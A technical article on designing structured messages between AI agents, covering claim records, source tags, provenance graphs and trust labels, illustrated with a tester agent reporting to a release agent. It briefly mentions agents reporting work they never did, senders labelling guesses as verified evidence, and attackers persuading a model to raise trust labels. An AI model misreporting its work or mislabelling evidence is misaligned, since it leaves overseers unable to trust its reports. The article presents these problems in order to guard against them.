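# Tracking sources, checks, confidence and assumptions in messages between AI agents

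## What is lost when one AI agent reports to another

AI agents that work in teams send each other their conclusions in messages, usually a few lines of ordinary prose. These messages tend to leave out where a conclusion came from, how the sending agent checked it, how likely it is to be wrong, and what it depends on. The team's designer can instead require every message to include this information in separate fields that a program can read. The receiving agent, or whoever reviews the message, can then reject a claim whose support is missing or weak.

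### Agents, runtimes and judges

On its own, a language model can only take in text and produce text. In *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, Granados (2026) describes how the model suggests a list of steps, the user carries them out by hand, and the model, which has no access to the results, fills in whatever is missing with guesses.

An agent is a language model in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study by Gradient Institute for the Australian government, defines the loop as one in which the model plans how to make progress, acts on its surroundings, observes the outcome and repeats. The model acts through tool calls, which are short pieces of structured text that name a tool and fill in its arguments. In an example from Model Context Protocol (2026), a project that maintains a standard for such calls, the tool is `get_weather` and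 the argument is New York. The reply contains a short weather report as text and a flag showing that no error occurred.

The model only writes each call as text. Ordinary software around it reads the call, executes it and feeds the result back as more text. Reid and colleagues call this software the harness, and it is also called the runtime. The runtime handles every call and result, and in a sound design the model cannot rewrite it, so the runtime's logs do not depend on the model's account of what it did.

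Larger jobs go to several agents, and often one of them, the orchestrator, splits up the job, hands out the parts and combines the results. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant manager agent that organises an urgent ingredient order by asking supplier agents for prices and delivery times. In a software company, the parts may form a pipeline in which one agent writes a change, another tests it and a third releases it.

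At some point, a person, a program or another language model judges whether to accept a claim or a piece of work. When the judge is a model, developers often give it a rubric, which is a list of grading criteria. According to *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), rubrics have let developers train models by reward even on tasks that no program can grade.

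### A one-line report

Suppose a company wants to remove an endpoint, an address at which one of its services answers requests from other programs. A tester agent examines the change. A release agent will put it into production. The tester makes several dozen tool calls and then sends this:

> Tests pass, nothing else uses the endpoint, safe to release.

The line makes three different kinds of claim but gives them equal weight. "Tests pass" reports the result of an event. "Nothing else uses the endpoint" is a claim that something doesn't exist, which is harder to establish. "Safe to release" is a judgement based on the other two.

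The release agent cannot tell where any of these claims came from. The tester may have run the tests itself, read a dashboard, or relied on what the agent that wrote the code told it. The claim about other services may come from a search or a two-year-old document, or it may just be the model's guess. A claim is testimony if its only support is that another agent said it. People rely on testimony too. Marchal and colleagues point out that nobody has the time or capacity to master every subject, so everyone depends on scientists, journalists and other experts, and increasingly on AI agents that consult other AI agents. Unlike the release agent, though, a person usually knows whether the source was a scientist or a stranger.

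The receiving agent also cannot tell what the reporting agent checked. "Tests pass" could mean that the full test suite passed, or only that eleven tests around the changed file passed before the last edit. If the agent looked for programs that use an endpoint by searching for its name, it found those that contain the full address but missed any that assemble the address while running. The agent may not have checked anything, since agents sometimes report work they never did.

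The message also doesn't show how sure the tester is of each claim. The tester may have excellent grounds for the test result and little better than a hunch about the other services, but it states both with the same certainty. Reid and colleagues list frequently misstated confidence among the known weaknesses of language models, along with made-up answers and losing track of a long task, so an assured tone is weak evidence that a claim is well founded.

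Lastly, the line omits what the tester assumed and what it did not look at. The tester may have assumed that the test environment matches production, or that every service the company runs is in the repositories it searched. It may also have been able to report that it never looked at scripts that customers run on their own machines. Because the line mentions none of this, the release agent can't tell whether the tester looked and found nothing or did not look.

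When the tester wrote its line, it still had much of this information, including the commands, their output and the list of searched repositories. The release agent could repeat all the work, or read the tester's entire transcript if it has access and the transcript is not too long to be useful. Otherwise it has to trust the tester.

### How handoffs go wrong

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied where such handoffs fail by auditing 824 execution logs from multi-agent systems, with each message between agents as the unit of analysis. Several annotators labeled the errors and resolved their disagreements over several rounds. The errors fell into four types. The last column below applies each type to the release example.

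| Type of error | Share | What happens | In the release example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal corruption | 36.8% | A wrong or malformed intermediate result enters the chain, and later agents reuse it as true | The search missed a caller, and "nothing else uses the endpoint" goes forward as fact |
| Data gap | 29.1% | The message leaves out a condition, a unit or a boundary case | The tester ran only some of the tests and did not mention it |
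| Referential drift | 27.3% | Two agents use the same word for different things | "The endpoint" means version 1 to the tester and version 2 to the release agent |
| Capability gap | 6.8% | The task goes to an agent that lacks the skill for it | The tester passes judgement on release risk, which it has no means to assess |

The annotators agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84. This statistic measures agreement among several raters beyond what chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. The percentages add up to 100, so they show each type's share of the classified errors, not how often messages contain errors. Lin and colleagues also derived the types from the same logs in which they counted the errors, so other systems may well show a different mix.

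Still, data gaps and signal corruption make up about 66% of the errors, and message design can help with both. If a field is required, a program can detect when it is missing, and a pointer to the original result lets the receiver check the claim against it. Exact identifiers prevent much of the referential drift. Capability gaps depend on which agent gets which task, so a better message format will hardly reduce them.

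Lin and colleagues built AgentAsk, which puts a small model at each handoff to decide whether to ask a question, which agent to ask, and how to phrase it. They trained the small model on examples from a stronger one, then by reinforcement learning that rewarded questions that cleared the matter up and penalized asking too often. AgentAsk raised accuracy by up to 4.69% across five benchmarks and added less than 10% to cost and delay. But a question to the tester brings back more of the tester's prose. If the tester's search missed a caller, the tester will probably still answer yes when asked "are you sure nothing else uses it?"

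### What A2A and MCP leave open

The two communication standards most relevant to this problem are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to its tools and data, and the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A), which connects one agent to another. In the restaurant example, the manager agent would read its own stock through MCP and deal with the suppliers through A2A. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, and Google published A2A in April 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation has hosted both since August 2026. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported the move as a step towards mixing agents and tools from different vendors without custom connections.

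The current version of MCP is named after its release date, 2026-07-28, and the next is due on 30 March 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026). The current version removed sessions. Each request now includes the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities, so any copy of a server can answer it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Tool names are in the HTTP headers, so a gateway can use them for routing without opening the message. Messages must follow JSON-RPC 2.0, in which a request has an identifier, a method and parameters, and the response contains either a result or an error (Model Context Protocol, 2026). These rules cover the format and delivery of messages. The weather report in the example above doesn't give the station, the time of measurement or the margin of error, and the tool's author can choose whether to include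 them.

A2A is at version 1.0, which its maintainers froze on 12 March 2026. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, summarizes it as four objects: an Agent Card, which describes an agent and gives its address; a Task, which is the unit of work; a Message; and an Artifact, which is what the task produced. In A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a Message has eight fields. Three are required: an identifier, the sender's role and the content. The others link the message to a conversation and to tasks, name any extensions in use, and hold free-form metadata. No field is for a claim's source, checks, confidence or assumptions. Artifacts, which are the specification's preferred way to deliver results, lack such fields too. An agent may put this information in the metadata, but the receiver cannot count on finding it there or on understanding it.

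A task also has a state, and "completed" officially means that the task finished successfully. But in the sample code that Ghumare reproduces, the agent's own program sets the state to "completed" and attaches the text "Done!", so the state is another claim the sender makes about itself. Signed Agent Cards do not help either, because the signature lets a client verify that nobody has altered the agent's description, not that the agent's reports are right.

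The omission is deliberate, because A2A's designers treat the agent at the other end as opaque. A client can see that agent's card, its tasks and their states, but not its tools, memory or plans. That suits a company dealing with a supplier. Jones and Blount add that writing the rules of every field of business into the core protocol would make it harder to implement and slower to change, so those rules belong in extensions. An agent lists its extensions in its card, and both sides must understand any compulsory ones before they start. Payment systems already use extensions to carry proof that someone authorised a purchase. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes a traceability extension that adds a structured log of an agent's actions. An extension could also add fields for sources and checks, but somebody has to define them.

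### Beliefs that nobody can inspect

Earlier standards tried to specify what a message means as well as how it travels. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) grew out of a US defence research programme around 1990, and the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) later produced its own language, FIPA-ACL. Both built on speech act theory, a branch of philosophy that treats saying something as a kind of action, like promising or ordering. *A semantics approach for KQML*, by Labrou and Finin, defined KQML's messages by the mental states of the agents involved. FIPA (2002) made its library of message types a formal standard. Under its definition of "inform", the sender must believe the proposition, intend the receiver to believe it too, and not already think that the receiver knows whether it is true. An agent that used one of the message types had to follow its definition,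 a requirement FIPA had already set out in a draft.

By this standard, the tester may send "tests pass" only if it believes that the tests pass. Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, objected in 1998 that no receiver can verify this. A standard is useful only if people can test whether an agent complies with it, so that they can find out which side was at fault when an exchange breaks down. To check an agent that announces rain, an inspector might look for the word "raining" in a part of its memory labelled "beliefs", but most agents have no such part, and without one, anyone can attribute any belief to the agent. Even two agents with identical entries there may behave differently because the rest of their code differs. Compliance therefore rests on the designer's assurance that the program complies, which the designer can give whether or not it is true.

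Language models have not made this easier. The release agent cannot inspect the tester to find out what it believes, and when agents belong to different companies, A2A deliberately hides their internals from each other. Even confirming that the tester believes its report would not help much, because a bad search might have led it to sincerely believe that nothing else uses the endpoint.

In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh argued that definitions based on beliefs and intentions do not suit independent agents built in different ways, and proposed a social account that bases meaning on what is public. For example, a bidder at an auction owes the price whatever they privately intended, because convention settles what a bid means. On such a view, "tests pass" commits the sender to something, but others can hold it to that commitment only if they can see what happened.

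These losses are a reason to keep records. The runtime executed the test command, so it can log the command, the exact version of the code and the output. The release agent, a judge or an engineer six months later can then compare that log with the claim. For "nothing else uses the endpoint", the record would hold the search terms, the repositories searched and the number of matches, which also shows where the tester did not search. "Safe to release" is a judgement that no tool call produces, but the tester can list the claims and assumptions it rests on, so that a receiver who rejects one of them knows to reject the judgement as well. Marchal and colleagues similarly ask that AI agents that deal in knowledge make falsifiable claims and have technical systems that track where information came from.

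A supplier may not want to show a customer how its agents work, but a record can be much narrower than a transcript, covering the evidence for one claim and leaving everything else private. An organisation that runs all the agents, as in the release example, can require these records. If the agents belong to different organisations, those organisations have to agree on the records first.

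## Dividing a message into claims and choosing the fields

The tester's one-line report combined three claims, so the release agent could not accept one and reject another. The designer's first job is to split such a message into claim records. Each record holds one checkable statement, an identifier that other records can point to, and fields that describe what supports the statement.

### One statement per record

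If a single record contains "tests pass and nothing else uses the endpoint", a judge might find a clean test log in the evidence and accept the whole sentence. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports this as a recurring error in automatic fact-checking. When a statement with several parts was not split, the model accepted all of it on evidence for only some of the parts.

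Splitting too far also causes errors. "No other service calls the endpoint in the 38 repositories searched" could become "no other service calls the endpoint" and "the search covered 38 repositories". Without the limit on the search, the first claim is broader than the one the tester made. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) cites earlier findings that aggressive splitting strips context in this way and adds noise. It proposes keeping the parts but scoring the evidence for them against the full claim.

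Finer records also take more work to produce. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) compared identifying verifiable claims sentence by sentence with doing so fact by fact. Accuracy was about the same, but splitting into facts took far more computation, so the researchers used sentences. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) tested splitting on real-world claims for which people had matched evidence to each part. Splitting helped when every part had its own evidence and a reliable verdict, but made no difference or made results worse when the evidence was coarse and the verdicts were unreliable.

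A reasonable rule is to split a statement when one part could be false while the other is true and the two parts rest on different evidence. This rule separates the test result from the claim about other services. A thousand tests don't need a thousand records, because one log covers them all.

Each record must also make sense on its own. Outside the conversation, a reader of "The tests pass at this commit" can't tell which commit is meant, so the text should name it. *DecMetrics* (2025) treats this rewriting as a separate step after splitting, along with setting aside content that nobody could verify, such as examples and hypotheticals.

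A second model could split the sender's prose into claims afterwards. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) offers three tests for this. Every extracted claim must follow from the original text, the claims together must cover everything checkable in it, and no claim may lose context that would change the verdict. The paper's tool, Claimify, passed the first test for 99% of its claims. It also flags passages with several plausible readings when the context doesn't settle which is right. The sender doesn't have to infer the intended reading, so it is usually better placed to do the splitting. A second model can still compare the records with the sender's prose to check whether an awkward claim was left out.

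A claim has to keep the same identifier across messages. If the tester renumbers its claims in the next message, every earlier reference to c2 points to the wrong claim. In one simple scheme, the model uses short labels within a message and the runtime adds a unique message number, giving m207/c2. A corrected claim gets a new identifier and a pointer to the old one.

### The fields

| Field | Contents | Values | Author |
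|---|---|---|---|
| Text | One statement that makes sense alone | Free text | Model |
| Kind | What sort of statement it is | Event, absence or judgement | Model |
| Sources | Pointers to tool calls, documents or other claims | List, "none" or "unknown" | Model picks them, runtime confirms that they exist |
| Check | What ran, and the result | Passed, failed or undetermined, with details; or "none" | Runtime |
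| Confidence | The probability that the statement is true | Whole number from 0 to 100, or "unknown" | Model |
| Assumptions | What the sender took as true without checking | List, "none" or "unknown" | Model |
| Unknowns | Relevant questions that the sender knows it has not answered | List or "none" | Model |
| Time of validity | When the check took place and when the claim expires | Times, "none" or "unknown" | Runtime |

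The kind and check result fields take values from closed lists because programs act on them. If one agent writes "verified" and another writes "looks good", a model has to interpret the difference. The text, assumptions and unknowns fields need free wording because no designer can list everything an agent might assume.

The kind of claim determines what support to expect. One log entry can support a claim that an event happened. A sender claiming that something is absent also needs to say how much it searched. A sender making a judgement needs to give the claims the judgement rests on.

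US intelligence analysts have to make a similar division when they write for policymakers. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually known as ICD 203, is a directive from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. It requires analysts to separate the underlying information from their assumptions and judgements. An assumption is a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgement is a conclusion drawn from information, analysis and assumptions.

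The directive also helps with a practical difficulty, which is that any claim depends on endless assumptions, starting with the assumption that the computer works. Under ICD 203, analysts must state an assumption when the argument hinges on it or when it fills an important gap in the information. They must also explain what happens to the judgement if the assumption is wrong. "Staging matches production" clearly qualifies in the release example. (Staging is the copy of the live system on which the tests run.)

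The confidence field in a claim record holds a probability, so it corresponds to what ICD 203 calls "likelihood", the probability of an event. The directive uses "confidence" for how solid the basis of a judgement is, and it forbids analysts to combine the two in one sentence. A reader can judge how solid the basis is from the sources and the check.

### "None", "unknown" and a missing field

Every field in the table should be required, including those that will often be empty. In the assumptions field, "none" means that the sender considered the question and found nothing, while "unknown" means that it considered the question and cannot tell. If the field is missing, the sender never answered. The receiver can hold the sender accountable for an answer of "none" and decide whether an "unknown" is worth investigating, but it should send back a record with a missing field.

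JSON, the text format that most of these systems use for structured data, allows an empty list, the special value `null` or no field at all, and programs often treat the three alike. An empty list may also be a default that nobody filled in. So it is safer to write "none" or "unknown" and have the schema reject empty lists and nulls.

A model that has to fill in a required field may write filler. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) reports this behaviour in gpt-5.4-nano under constrained decoding, in which software blocks any next token that would break the format. When the model had to answer maths problems in XML, it put placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" where the answer belonged, and its accuracy fell by 59 percentage points. JSON didn't cause this problem, but a field that accepts only a substantive answer encourages the same behaviour.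 "Unknown" therefore has to be a valid answer that doesn't get the record rejected automatically.

### Who writes each field

How strong a field is as evidence depends on what filled it in. A field reading "result: passed" is strong evidence if the runtime copied it from the test program and weak evidence if the model wrote it.

Fields that the model writes are self-reported. They record what the sender claims, so others can later hold it to those claims, and some information, such as which assumptions the model made, can come only from the model. But nothing stops the model from inventing an answer, so a receiver that uses such a field is relying on the sender's word.

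Fields that the runtime writes are attested, meaning that a party the sender cannot control recorded them. They show that a command ran and what it returned, but not whether it was the right command. If the tester searches for the wrong address, the runtime will accurately record zero matches. Attestation also assumes that the receiver trusts whoever operates the runtime, which is simple within one company but harder between two.

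The receiver can also do the work itself. If the release agent reruns the tests, its result doesn't depend on the tester, but the tests have to run twice. The release agent should write its verdict in a separate record that points to m207/c1 and leave the tester's message unchanged. For any third agent, that verdict is again testimony unless a runtime recorded the rerun.

The runtime and the model both have to contribute to the sources field. The runtime can confirm that tool call 44 exists, but the model decided that call 44 supports c2, and that decision may be wrong. *The Warrant Gap* borrows the idea of a warrant from argumentation theory, where evidence has to justify a claim, not just accompany it. A pointer shows only that the sender attached some evidence, so a judge still has to read that evidence and decide whether the claim follows.

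In general, the runtime should write everything it can observe, and the model should write only the rest. This also means the model has less to do.

### The release message in full

In this version of the tester's report, each record separates the self-reported fields from the attested ones.

```json
{
  "message_id": "m207",
  "from": "tester",
  "to": "release",
  "claims": [
    {
      "id": "c1",
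      "self_reported": {
        "text": "The test suite passes at commit 4e7a91c.",
        "kind": "event",
        "sources": ["call31"],
        "assumptions": "none",
        "unknowns": "none",
        "confidence_percent": 99
      },
      "attested": {
        "check": {
          "call": "call31",
          "command": "make test-all",
          "commit": "4e7a91c",
          "exit_code": 0,
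          "result": "passed"
        },
        "checked_at": "2026-12-04T14:02:11Z",
        "valid_until": "none"
      }
    },
    {
      "id": "c2",
      "self_reported": {
        "text": "No other service calls the endpoint /v1/invoices.",
        "kind": "absence",
        "sources": ["call44"],
        "assumptions": [
          {
            "id": "a1",
            "text": "The 41 repositories hold every service we run.",
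            "if_false": "A service outside them may call the endpoint."
          }
        ],
        "unknowns": [
          "Do the three unsearched repositories call it?",
          "Does any service assemble the address while running?"
        ],
        "confidence_percent": 85
      },
      "attested": {
        "check": {
          "call": "call44",
          "command": "search-repos '/v1/invoices'",
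          "repositories_total": 41,
          "repositories_searched": 38,
          "matches": 0,
          "result": "undetermined"
        },
        "checked_at": "2026-12-04T14:09:40Z",
        "valid_until": "2026-12-05T14:09:40Z"
      }
    },
    {
      "id": "c3",
      "self_reported": {
        "text": "Commit 4e7a91c is safe to release.",
        "kind": "judgement",
        "sources": ["c1", "c2"],
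        "assumptions": [
          {
            "id": "a2",
            "text": "Staging matches production.",
            "if_false": "c1 no longer supports c3."
          }
        ],
        "unknowns": "none",
        "confidence_percent": 80
      },
      "attested": {
        "check": "none",
        "checked_at": "none",
        "valid_until": "2026-12-05T14:09:40Z"
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

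The release agent can now see that c1 is well supported. The exit code is the number a program returns when it finishes, and zero conventionally means success. The claim has no expiry because it concerns one fixed version of the code. The runtime marks c2 as undetermined because the search covered only 38 of 41 repositories, which is not enough to establish whether a caller exists. That claim expires after a day because any team could add a call to the endpoint.

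No tool call produced c3, so its check is "none". Its support consists of c1, c2 and an assumption about staging that nobody tested.

### What published designs do

*From Black Box to Data Contract* describes UpFormat, which Rajagopal, Mendes and Rabinovich developed at the freelance marketplace Upwork. UpFormat uses the whole message as its unit. A message has identifiers, a timestamp, a payload, an explanation and one of six states, such as "completed" or "needsHumanDecision". An optional extension adds a confidence between 0 and 1. The tester's three claims would share one state and, unless someone divided the payload further, one confidence figure.

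*Auditable Public Artifacts for Model-Independent Deliberation* (Mashayekhi, 2026) divides messages more finely, into seven types of object, including claims, evidence, objections, revisions and decisions. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Each piece of supporting evidence points to what it supports. A decision must list its unresolved issues, and a final decision may not leave out an open objection that the objector marked as blocking.

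In *PatchBoard* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), agents propose edits to a shared JSON document instead of sending each other messages. For each task, a model called the Architect first writes the document's schema and lists which agents may write to which parts. For example, one agent may be allowed to add draft claims, while only another may set their status. A fixed program, the kernel, tries each edit on a temporary copy and commits it only if the format is valid, the agent has permission and the result fits the schema. It logs the edits it rejects.

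The designs differ most in who or what writes the important fields. In UpFormat, ordinary code sets the state, but it uses a confidence score that the model made up. If a model searching for freelancers reports that it can proceed but gives a confidence of 0.45, the code overrules it and calls in a human, because the score is below the threshold of 0.5. Rajagopal and colleagues acknowledge that the same prompt may yield 0.45 in one run and 0.52 in another, so the same case might reach a human in one run and not in the next.

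Mashayekhi's draft sorts evidence into verified traces, external evidence, model-generated analysis and hypotheses, and it bars senders from presenting a model's figures as independent observations. But the draft defines no signatures, so a dishonest sender can label a guess as a verified trace. Its identifiers are hashes computed from the content, so any edit produces a new one. As Mashayekhi notes, a hash doesn't show who wrote something, how fresh it is or whether it is true.

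PatchBoard has the most evidence behind it. Zhang and colleagues injected 200 faults of each type into three systems: PatchBoard, an unstructured shared memory, and a shared JSON memory without PatchBoard's write permissions and transactional checks. Unauthorised edits succeeded 68% of the time in the unstructured memory, 52% in the JSON memory and never in PatchBoard. Structure alone therefore did little to stop agents from editing each other's fields. PatchBoard was less effective against false claims in valid form, accepting 43% of them, compared with 66% for the JSON memory.

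PatchBoard also completed 84.6% of 630 simulated household tasks, while two existing frameworks completed 61.6% and 30.8%. Although the format improved coordination, it did not make the agents more truthful. On questions that required evidence from documents, all three systems were about equally accurate, and one of the other frameworks made the fewest unsupported claims.

None of the three designs has every field in the table above. Mashayekhi's draft has no confidence field. It also does not allow decimals, which is partly why the example gives confidence as a whole-number percentage. The draft is one independent researcher's proposal, officially a work in progress, and expires on 13 February 2027. UpFormat has no published evaluation.

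### What the structure costs

The tester's original line takes about a dozen tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and the JSON version takes several hundred. The runtime writes much of the JSON, so the tester's model doesn't have to generate that part, but the release agent has to read all of it. This overhead is usually small compared with the work itself. In one PatchBoard run that Zhang and colleagues broke down, schema and context overhead took 1.5% of 40,300 tokens, or about 14% if the Architect's setup and the verifier's calls are included. PatchBoard still used fewer tokens per completed task than either rival framework, because it failed less often.

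A more serious worry is that a required format makes models reason worse. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) raised it in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, which tested five models that are now old. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 76% of a set of school maths problems in plain text and 75% in JSON of its own design, but only 49% when it had to follow a given schema. Scores on classification tasks often held steady or improved. The order of the fields caused some of the losses. On a word puzzle, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always wrote its answer before its reasons, so it never worked the problem out first.

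Later tests confirm the effect for some models but find little or none in others. Lee and colleagues compared ten models and found average losses in all six whose weights are public. Three of the four commercial models lost little or nothing when constrained decoding was off. Most of the loss came from the request for a format, not from the software that enforced it, so a better decoder won't fix it. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) also cites a causal analysis that found no effect in 43 of 48 scenarios.

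Fan's explanation is that formatting competes with reasoning when a model has little spare capacity. On hard maths problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89% with or without a long JSON schema, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 89% to 53% with the schema. Lee and colleagues found no loss in Haiku 4.5, but their schemas were simpler. Fan's limit on output length also cut off about half of Haiku's answers, and quadrupling the limit raised its score to 84%. GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points without any cut-offs, so the length limit doesn't explain all of the losses.

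Sonnet's immunity is less certain than the headline figure suggests. When Fan reran the long schema later, Sonnet scored only 60% and 63%. Fan attributes the drop to a change on the provider's side because the other conditions stayed stable, but a drop only with the long schema could also mean that the format matters. The stronger Claude Opus 4.7 lost five points on competition problems, too few to rule out chance. Newer models probably have more spare capacity, though they also get harder work.

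Letting the model finish thinking before it has to fill in any fields is a remedy that adds fairly little computation for messages between agents. In Fan's tests, reasoning first and formatting second recovered 80% of the lost accuracy for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini. Lee and colleagues tried two separate calls, one to answer and one to reformat, which significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in two. The second call roughly doubled the tokens and added a delay. The tester has already done most of its thinking by the time it reports, so it needs the extra tokens and time only to reformat one message, not to repeat the whole job.

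The exception is a judgement such as c3, which the model may form only as it writes the record. The model should argue the point in prose first, and the record for c3 should come after those for c1 and c2. Designers should be careful with frameworks that force the model to send its report as a tool call straight away. Fan found that GPT-4o-mini's accuracy dropped from 60% to 10% when it had to submit its answers this way, because it skipped the reasoning.

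Short schemas help too. Haiku scored 90% with a single reasoning field, 86% with structured steps and 55% with the long schema. This is another reason to leave fields to the runtime and to write records only for claims that a receiver will act on. If the tester asks where the log files are, a line of prose is enough.

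## Recording where each claim came from

The sources field in the release message holds only identifiers, such as `call44` and `c1`. A judge can look them up but still has to work out what kind of support each one offers. A source tag makes this explicit by pairing each identifier with its kind of origin.

### Six kinds of source

| Kind | What the sender relied on | What the tag must point to | In the release example |
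|---|---|---|---|
| Direct observation | Something it read in its original form | The runtime's record of the reading, with the object, its version and the time | The routing file at commit 4e7a91c no longer lists the endpoint |
| Tool result | The output of a program that processed something | The tool call and the relevant part of its output | c1, from the exit code of call31 |
| Document | Text that somebody wrote | Address, excerpt, content hash and time of retrieval | A blog post about partners moving to version 2 |
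| Testimony | Another agent's claim | The identifier of that claim | The coding agent's claim that the mobile app uses version 2 |
| Inference | Its own reasoning from other claims | The identifiers of all the premises | c3, from c1, c2 and assumption a2 |
| Absence | A search that found nothing | The query, the method, the time, and the places searched and left out | c2, from a text search of 38 of 41 repositories |

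An agent receives everything through its runtime, so observations and tool results differ only in how much they depend on other software. The tester sees the file's own text when it opens the routing file, but when it searches the repositories, it also relies on the search program, which may skip compressed files or use last week's index. Tool results get a separate tag so that the judge knows to ask about the program as well.

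A document's tag needs four details because web pages change and disappear. The same address may lead to different text next week. The content hash shows whether the page has changed, but it can't restore the old wording, so the tag also needs an excerpt. A model that types out a quotation can get it wrong or make it up, so it is safer for the model to mark where the excerpt begins and ends and for the runtime to copy the words. The excerpt should include any exceptions, such as "except for enterprise customers".

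When an agent reports that something is absent, the search method determines what the agent could have found. Suppose all requests pass through a gateway that logs them. A month of those logs would include requests from services that assemble the address while running, which the tester's text search misses. The logs could still miss a billing job that runs once a quarter.

A claim may also come from a model's training. The model then has no source to cite, so the tag should be "none", even if a relevant document was in its context.

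A note in long-term memory is only as good as the material behind it, so memory doesn't count as a seventh kind of source. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends storing each note with its source, time, author, supporting evidence and a record of how the agent transformed the original. Without these details, a later reader can judge the note only by its wording.

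### What PROV records and what it leaves out

The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, published a general model for such records in 2013. The model, called PROV, has three basic elements. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a result. An activity is something that happens over a period of time, such as a test run. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. Named relations connect them. For the tester's first claim, the main ones look like this:

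```
call31      used             commit 4e7a91c
log31       wasGeneratedBy   call31
reporting   used             log31
c1          wasGeneratedBy   reporting
c1          wasDerivedFrom   log31
```

Here `call31` is the test run, `log31` is its output, and `reporting` is the step in which the tester wrote its message. The tester is the agent responsible for both activities. A reader can trace c1 back to the exact version of the code. The runtime can write the first four lines from what it observed. The last line is about content. It records that the claim was derived from the log, meaning that the claim is a transformed version of the log, so a judge has to decide whether that is true or take the tester's word for it.

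Now suppose the tests failed and the tester misread the log. All five lines would stay the same, because PROV treats the claim as an entity like any other file and has no relation for recording whether the claim matches the log.

Wang and colleagues surveyed 71 works on tracing what agents do and proposed nine relations for doing so. Seven are PROV relations or stricter versions of them. The other two, support and contradiction, have no counterpart in PROV. Evidence supports a claim if, taken as given, it justifies the claim to a degree the judges set in advance. A claim based on a misread log is therefore derived from the log but not supported by it. If the gateway log shows yesterday's request from the billing service to `/v1/invoices`, it contradicts c2, but PROV could only list both, without recording that they conflict.

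Anyone can judge whether evidence supports a claim by reading both, without knowing how the agent worked, so more detailed logs don't help with that judgment. Wang and colleagues advise teams that want auditable agents to log individual steps and spend the rest of their budget on rules for judging support and on the ability to replay a run.

Responsibility between agents is harder to record. PROV can show that one agent acted on behalf of another. But as Wang and colleagues point out, a log that contains an agent's message does not show that the message changed the outcome. To find out, someone would have to replay the work without the message. Their nine relations don't include responsibility, which they list as a candidate for a tenth. If the release breaks billing, the records will show who wrote c2 and who relied on it, but not whose job it was to search the remaining three repositories.

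### Two agents and one web page

Before removing the endpoint, the release agent asks a documentation agent and a support agent whether outside partners still use it. Both reply that the partners moved to version 2 in September. If the release agent tags the replies only as testimony from two agents, it seems to have two sources that agree.

Both agents, however, took their answer from the same post on the company's developer blog. This is the tag in the support agent's own record:

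```json
{
  "kind": "document",
  "address": "https://dev.example.com/blog/invoices-v2",
  "excerpt": "Partners will move to version 2 in September.",
  "sha256": "9b1e…c407",
  "retrieved_at": "2026-12-04T13:40:05Z"
}
```

The documentation agent's tag has the same address and hash, so the release agent has one source and would be overconfident if it counted the post twice. The post also announced a plan, and neither agent checked whether the partners had moved.

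The release agent's runtime can detect the shared source if every testimony tag points to a specific claim and not just to an agent. The runtime follows each testimony tag to the other agent's record and each inference to its premises. It stops at observations, tool results, documents and searches, which don't point to further claims. Then it compares the endpoints for each reply. Equal hashes mean the same text, and identical excerpts at different addresses suggest that one page was copied from the other. This comparison will miss some shared origins. For example, two dashboards may draw on one database without either tool's output showing this.

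The chain also ends where material enters the system. The graphs that Wang and colleagues describe don't record what activity generated an outside document, so they can't show where the blog's author got the date.

A complete chain of sources identifies only where a claim originated. A claim derived from a summary also derives from the page behind the summary, but that page may not support the claim. For example, if a post supports "the partners planned to move", an agent might accept that as enough for "the partners have moved", although the post doesn't establish it. A judge therefore has to compare the final claim with the original text.

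### Trust labels

Knowing the origin also lets a designer treat some origins as less trustworthy than others. Computer security has a method for this, information-flow control, which labels data and calculates how the labels combine. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, apply it to agents that keep information between requests. In a simple version, it works as follows:

1. The designer puts trust levels in order, for example untrusted, internal and verified.
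2. The runtime labels each piece of content as it arrives. An email from outside is untrusted, and the output of the company's own test program is verified.
3. When a step combines several inputs, its output takes the lowest trust level among them.
4. Each tool has a minimum level, and the runtime refuses a call if any input is below it.

If T(x) is the trust level of x, an output y made from inputs x₁ to xₙ has

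T(y) = min(T(x₁), …, T(xₙ)).

Suppose a customer emails to say it has stopped using the invoices endpoint, and the support agent summarises the email. Even a well-written summary is untrusted, because its only source is untrusted. If the release tool requires verified inputs, the runtime stops agents from passing the summary to it. A tool's output can also be less trusted than its input. For example, a web search returns untrusted text even when the query came from a trusted user.

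Girrens and Wang extend the rule to decisions. If an agent takes a step only because the email contained a certain statement, the email's label also applies to that step, even if the step uses none of the email's text.

The labels record who could have influenced a piece of text, not whether it is true, so the customer's email may be accurate and a verified test program may have a bug. The runtime has to assign the labels because an attacker could persuade the model to raise them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) therefore treats the labels and the software that propagates them as parts of the system that must be trustworthy.

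### When everything becomes untrusted

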